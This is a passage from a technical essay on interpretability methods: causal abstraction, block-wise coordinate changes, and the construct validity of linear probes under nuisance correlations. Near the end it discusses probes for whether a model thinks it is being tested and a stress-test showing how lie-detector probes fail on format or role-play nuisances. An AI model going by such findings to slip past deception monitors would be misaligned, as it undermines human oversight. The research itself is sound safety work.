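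Which side of the line the unedited activations lie on is better evidence than the right angle between the two diagonals, which Sutter and colleagues emphasise. An invertible change of coordinates can change the angle, but not which side the activations are on.

The result doesn't prove that Llama has no carry, because Llama might store it in a nonlinear form. Parasites also occur outside grammar and arithmetic. In a review such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", the adjectives determine the sentiment, but a map made the topic control it. Swapping the topic between food and entertainment multiplied the odds of the intended label, "positive" or "negative", by about 37 on average. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, so testing on new vocabulary doesn't expose parasites, although it did expose the lookup tables on the untrained Pythia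 model.

Researchers still disagree about what makes such a feature spurious. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues described illusions in which an edit uses a direction that has no effect on later layers. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable might also lie partly along such a direction, so using one isn't a fault in itself. Sutter and colleagues object to combining two directions that the model processes independently. But they define independence only informally, and judging it in the agreement example requires knowing that English verbs don't change with gender. A researcher studying an unfamiliar task may not know the equivalent facts.

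### Blocks that keep their causal meaning

Even a genuine abstraction may survive only some changes of coordinates. This matters because many concepts need a block of several coordinates, as the months do when they lie on a circle, and methods that learn such blocks often leave the coordinates within a block undetermined. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) identifies which changes preserve the abstraction when the representation is already divided into blocks, with one concept per block.

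They prove that applying any invertible function within each block preserves every causal abstraction built on the blocks. Reordering the coordinates also preserves them, if one keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction.

An exclusive-or shows what goes wrong when a change of coordinates mixes blocks. Let x₁ and x₂ be binary variables with values 0 and 1, each in its own block. Let y₁ be 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they agree, and let y₂ = x₂. Replacing x₁ and x₂ with y₁ and y₂ is invertible, so no information is lost. But setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, so one can no longer control the first concept by setting a coordinate to a fixed value.

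Mixing may still preserve a particular abstraction by chance. If the only concept in a block is whether x₁ and x₂ differ, we can flip both whenever some variable x₃ from another block is 1. This makes the block's coordinates depend on x₃ without changing whether x₁ and x₂ differ.

This is the kind of uniqueness theorem that measurement theory requires, although Zaghw and colleagues reach it through identifiability. The theorem explains why one should intervene on a whole block and attach no importance to its individual coordinates. It also adds a condition to Lee and Kondor's result about models with identical outputs. The linear maps that relate such models may mix blocks, so a researcher who transfers an intervention from one model to the other must also transfer the division into blocks.

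Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the idea with small networks that compress and reconstruct synthetic data generated from two pairs of numbers. They trained a reference network and ten others, and kept the four that reconstructed the data accurately enough. They then edited a block in the reference network to change one number, and transferred the edit to the other four. The decoded results differed from the correct ones by at most 1.2 per cent of the data's variance, compared with about 0.8 per cent for reconstruction without an edit. This is encouraging, but the networks' design matched the way the data were generated, so the method was not tested on realistic models.

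The theorem also takes the blocks and the abstraction as given. A correct change of coordinates preserves every effect of an intervention, including misleading ones, so it would preserve a parasite feature as faithfully as a genuine one.

### Choosing the edit before the test

A probe on the gender neuron would be perfectly accurate, and only an intervention can reveal that the model doesn't use that neuron. The edit that revealed this changed the neuron alone. The misleading result came from a search that was free to choose where to edit in order to change the verb. The same freedom, on a larger scale, lets an unrestricted φ fit any algorithm. Interventions therefore can't replace a limit on the readout class, because the search for an intervention also needs a limit.

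We can set that limit without assuming much about how the network encodes the concept if we fix the write direction before looking at the network's answers. For gender, we could use the difference between the average activations for sentences about women and sentences about men. In the example, this difference is (2, 0), and adding it to the man's activation leaves the verb unchanged, as it should. The approach also works for curved representations if the edit moves an activation to where activations for inputs with the new value normally lie. Engels and colleagues did something similar when they moved "Monday" to another day's position on the circle of weekdays. A success is then stronger evidence, because nobody chose the edit for its effect on the answer.

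Swaps also don't determine the scale type. Suppose a network stores birth years and an algorithm with a "year" variable passes every swap. If we replace the variable with the square of the year and have the algorithm's next step take the square root, the new algorithm predicts the same answer after every swap. So does one that stores the years under arbitrary code names and looks them up afterwards. Zaghw and colleagues show that, in general, two abstractions that group a block's values in the same way differ only in the names they give the groups.

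In measurement theory, this is a nominal scale. Even perfect interchange accuracy therefore does not support the claim that the network represents years in order or spaces them evenly, because each swap copies a value from another input. To test order or spacing, a researcher has to change the activation by chosen amounts and measure how much the answer changes, as Heinzerling and Inui did with Karl Popper's birth year.

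## Does an accurate readout measure the concept it is named after?

A readout usually takes its name from its training labels, so one trained on restaurant reviews labeled for good or bad service would be called a "service readout". High accuracy on new reviews isn't enough to justify that name. People who enjoy a meal tend to praise both the waiters and the food, so a readout that partly measures opinions of the food would also score well. This can happen with linear, quadratic and neural-network readouts, so one could object that the choice of function class is secondary.

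### Construct validity

Psychologists met the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use "construct" for an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that a test is supposed to reflect but that no single observation defines. A test has construct validity to the extent that evidence supports reading its scores as measures of the construct. In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough to predict sweating, but to claim that the test measures anxiety, one also has to rule out other explanations for the scores, such as academic ambition, for instance by finding that the scores are unrelated to the students' career aims.

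Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, divide the evidence for a measure's validity into two kinds. Convergent evidence shows that different ways of measuring a construct agree. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure doesn't just follow some other construct. Their classic example of a measure that failed is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, so there was no reason to think that they measured anything specifically social.

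Good service and good food go together, so a valid service score will correlate with food quality. But the score shouldn't change with the food when the service stays the same.

### Two perfect scores

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple example of how accuracy can miss this fault. The target, T, is 1 for good service and 0 for bad. N is 1 for good food and 0 for bad, and is a nuisance, meaning a different attribute that may correlate with the target. Klein compares the scores T and T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1 (0.6 in the table).

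| Service | Food | T | T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | bad | 0 | 0 |
| bad | good | 0 | 0.6 |
| good | bad | 1 | 1 |
| good | good | 1 | 1.6 |

T and T + 0.6N both rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if only the food improves, T stays the same while T + 0.6N rises by 0.6.

T and T + 0.6N are not versions of one scale. No recoding turns T into T + 0.6N, because it would have to send 0 to both 0 and 0.6. A cut-off at 0.8 recovers T from T + 0.6N, but it merges different scores, so it is not admissible for any of Stevens's scale types. (A yes-or-no classifier with this cut-off would make no errors in this noise-free case.) The scale type of T + 0.6N does not show that it measures something other than T. It could be a good interval scale for overall satisfaction, if diners care more about service than food.

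Even a cautious ordinal analysis, which accepts only comparisons that hold under every increasing recoding of the score, can reach a false conclusion. Suppose each restaurant review is scored T + 0.6N, where T is 1 if the review reports good service and N is 1 if it praises the food, and each is otherwise 0. Half the reviews of each of two restaurants report good service. Regardless of the service, 90 per cent of reviews praise the food at the first restaurant and 10 per cent at the second. The average score is 1.04 at the first and 0.56 at the second. At every threshold, the first restaurant has at least as large a share of reviews above it, so its average stays higher under every increasing recoding. But it would be false to conclude that the first restaurant has better service, since good service is equally common at both. Mayo-Wilson's rule blocks this inference because T + 0.6N isn't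 a permissible scale for service, but we can only learn that by finding out what affects the score.

### Equally accurate probes, unequal sensitivity

Klein tested how often this happens in the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four settings that each paired a concept with a nuisance. For each setting and model, Klein fitted 70 affine probes, which differed in layer, fitting method and hyperparameters such as the penalty on large weights. In the main experiment, the nuisance matched the concept in 90 per cent of the training texts.

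The test used texts edited so that only the nuisance changed. People had rewritten the restaurant reviews to reverse the opinion of the food. A language model made the other edits, such as swapping a surgeon's pronouns and first name, or changing "Would recommend" to "I would recommend". Two language models then judged the edits, and Klein kept those that both accepted. As a placebo, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms.

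Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in the score after such an edit, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two classes. A sensitivity of 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the concept does. The table gives the range of sensitivities among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01. The best AUROC was between 0.966 and 0.998 in every case.

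| Concept | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service | opinion of the food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment of a product review | first-person wording | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Sentiment of a product review | negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

For some service probes, rewriting the remarks about food moved the score most of the way to the other service class. The typical effect of a placebo edit was 0.01 to 0.06. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, so more accurate probes weren't reliably less sensitive.

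Convergent evidence alone wouldn't have exposed the problem, because every service probe close to the best moved as it should when an edit changed the service. The shifts were 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between the classes.

The exact figures for restaurants are less reliable than the pattern. Only 86 of the 210 food edits passed both judges. When Klein used all 210, the sensitivities were larger, but the probes ranked in much the same order.

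### Why a probe uses what it doesn't need

The training data caused most of the sensitivity. When the nuisance matched the concept in only half the training texts, the net effect on the most accurate probes stayed within 0.08 of zero for gender, first-person wording and negation, but still reached 0.28 for food in Qwen.

Negations occur in 64 per cent of negative product reviews and 30 per cent of positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both. Yet when Klein selected training reviews so that each of these nuisances matched the sentiment 90 per cent of the time, the probes were less sensitive to negation, with a median sensitivity of 0.05 to 0.06, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person wording.

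Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe for service can use food even when the activations show the service perfectly. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for service and one for food. Two training reviews with good service lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two with bad service at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the service coordinate classifies all four correctly, and the nearest review is 1 away from the boundary. The sign of the two coordinates' sum also classifies all four correctly, but the nearest review is 1.41 away. On data that a linear boundary can separate, logistic regression without a penalty approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which here gives food as much weight as service.

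This result depends on the choice of coordinates. If we halve the food coordinate, the probe with the widest margin gives food a quarter of the weight it gives service, measured in the original units. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) remove this dependence in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* by whitening the activations first, which needs no labels for the nuisance. On pictures of birds whose backgrounds usually match the species, whitening raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. It made no significant difference on a language task where the nuisance was negation.

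Whitening can't remove a nuisance that improves predictions. Holstege and colleagues derive a formula for the weights in a simplified model. With the values from their simulation, the formula implies that flipping the nuisance moves the score about 2 per cent as far as flipping the concept. If the noise in both features is half as large as the distance between the classes, this rises to 59 per cent.

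Overlapping directions are another cause, and probably explain part of what remained for food. Suppose good service adds (1, 0) to an activation and good food adds (0.8, 0.6). With uncorrelated training data, the difference between the class averages for service gives a readout with weights (1, 0), which responds to food with a sensitivity of 0.8. The weights (1, −4/3) respond just as strongly to service and not at all to food. Since these weights also define an affine readout, the error comes from the fitting method and not from the restriction to affine readouts. In Klein's restaurant data, the cosine between the service and food directions was 0.65 to 0.83, and this overlap affected logistic regression much less than it affected the difference of averages.

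### Choosing a probe with nuisance labels

Researchers normally keep the probe that is most accurate on held-out data. Klein compared this with choosing the probe that best identifies the concept when the concept and the nuisance disagree, as in reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. The second method requires nuisance labels but no edited texts. Klein also tried adding to the candidates probes fitted after removing the directions along which the nuisance shifts the average activation within each class. The table gives the nuisance sensitivity of the chosen probe in Qwen.

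| Concept and nuisance | Most accurate | Best when they disagree | Best when they disagree, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The average drop in AUROC was never above 0.012. That is worth accepting for anyone who has the labels, though a food sensitivity of 0.34 is still large.

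T + 0.6N would pass the rule perfectly even though it also depends on the food, because a review with good service and bad food scores 1, while one with bad service and good food scores 0.6. A more direct check is to hold the service fixed and see whether the score separates good food from bad. T + 0.6N separates them perfectly, while T does no better than chance. However, when Klein used this check to choose among the ordinary probes, it was less reliable and slightly increased the sensitivity to negation.

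### Nuisances nobody has named

All these checks require someone to think of the nuisance first, and prompt format is easy to overlook. To detect whether a model thinks it is being tested, researchers often train probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which differ in format as well as purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates the two by including test questions phrased casually and real requests rewritten as benchmark items. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), this work found that standard probes mainly track format, but that training on data where format and purpose vary independently recovers a genuine signal.

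Lie detectors show how hard it is to make the list complete. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying or deception. In one test, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]", so the true answer breaks the instruction. One probe had an AUROC of 0.899 at separating a model's ordinary answers from false ones the model gave while playing a role, such as a flat-earther. On the brackets test its AUROC was 0.105, so it usually ranked the false answer in the correct format above the true answer in the wrong format.

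The researchers also tested two other nuisances: how likely an answer is, and whether it agrees with the beliefs of the character the model is playing. In Google's Gemma 4, a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests, but its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers both followed the same role-play instruction. Something else caused this failure, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more nuisances to find.

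What counts as a nuisance also depends on the concept. They define a lie by what the model's default assistant character believes, so a probe that follows the flat-earther's beliefs fails to measure lying. The same probe could be a good measure of what a character believes. Campbell and Fiske made a similar point about questionnaires, where a habit of agreeing with every statement spoils one researcher's test but is the trait another wants to measure.

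### Does the function class still matter?

Klein tested only linear readouts, so the study doesn't show whether richer classes are more sensitive to nuisances, though they do have more ways to use them. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a neural-network probe recovered more information about spatial relations than a linear probe from the early layers of a model that matches text with pictures. But the same kind of network recovered about as much from the words of the text alone, without their order. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that probes on features from sparse autoencoders often performed worse than logistic regression when the test texts were in another language or used altered names. Neither paper measured sensitivity to a nuisance while holding the concept fixed.

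A function class can also be too small. Take the exclusive-or again, where the concept is whether two ±1 coordinates agree, and add a third coordinate, a nuisance that matches the concept 90 per cent of the time. The best affine readout by least squares ignores the first two coordinates and returns 0.8 times the nuisance. It has an AUROC of 0.90 but measures only the nuisance. A quadratic readout still recovers the concept exactly. The objection that the function class is secondary is therefore too strong, because restricting the readout to affine functions makes it invalid here.

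Still, an argument about readout classes cannot replace discriminant evidence. Lee and Kondor require that a readout class be able to follow any harmless change of coordinates. If an affine class contains a readout for service and one for food, it also contains every weighted sum of them, and a service readout contaminated by food will follow the change of coordinates as faithfully as a clean one. Their requirement protects a readout against arbitrary differences in how activations are represented. Construct validity concerns which attribute of the text the readout follows, which has to be tested by changing the text. Testing whether the network uses what the readout finds also requires interventions, which can produce their own false positives through parasite features.

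Scale type matters when researchers report the size of the nuisance sensitivity. Sensitivity is a ratio of differences, so changing the score's unit or zero point doesn't affect it, but a nonlinear recoding does. For T + 0.6N, the sensitivity is 0.6. If we pass the four scores through a steep logistic curve, they become probabilities of about 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, and the sensitivity falls to 0.11, even though the probe is as contaminated as before. Researchers who report sensitivity from probabilities could therefore make a probe look much less contaminated than it is. By contrast, the check that holds service fixed and compares the ranks of reviews with good and bad food gives the same result for either score.
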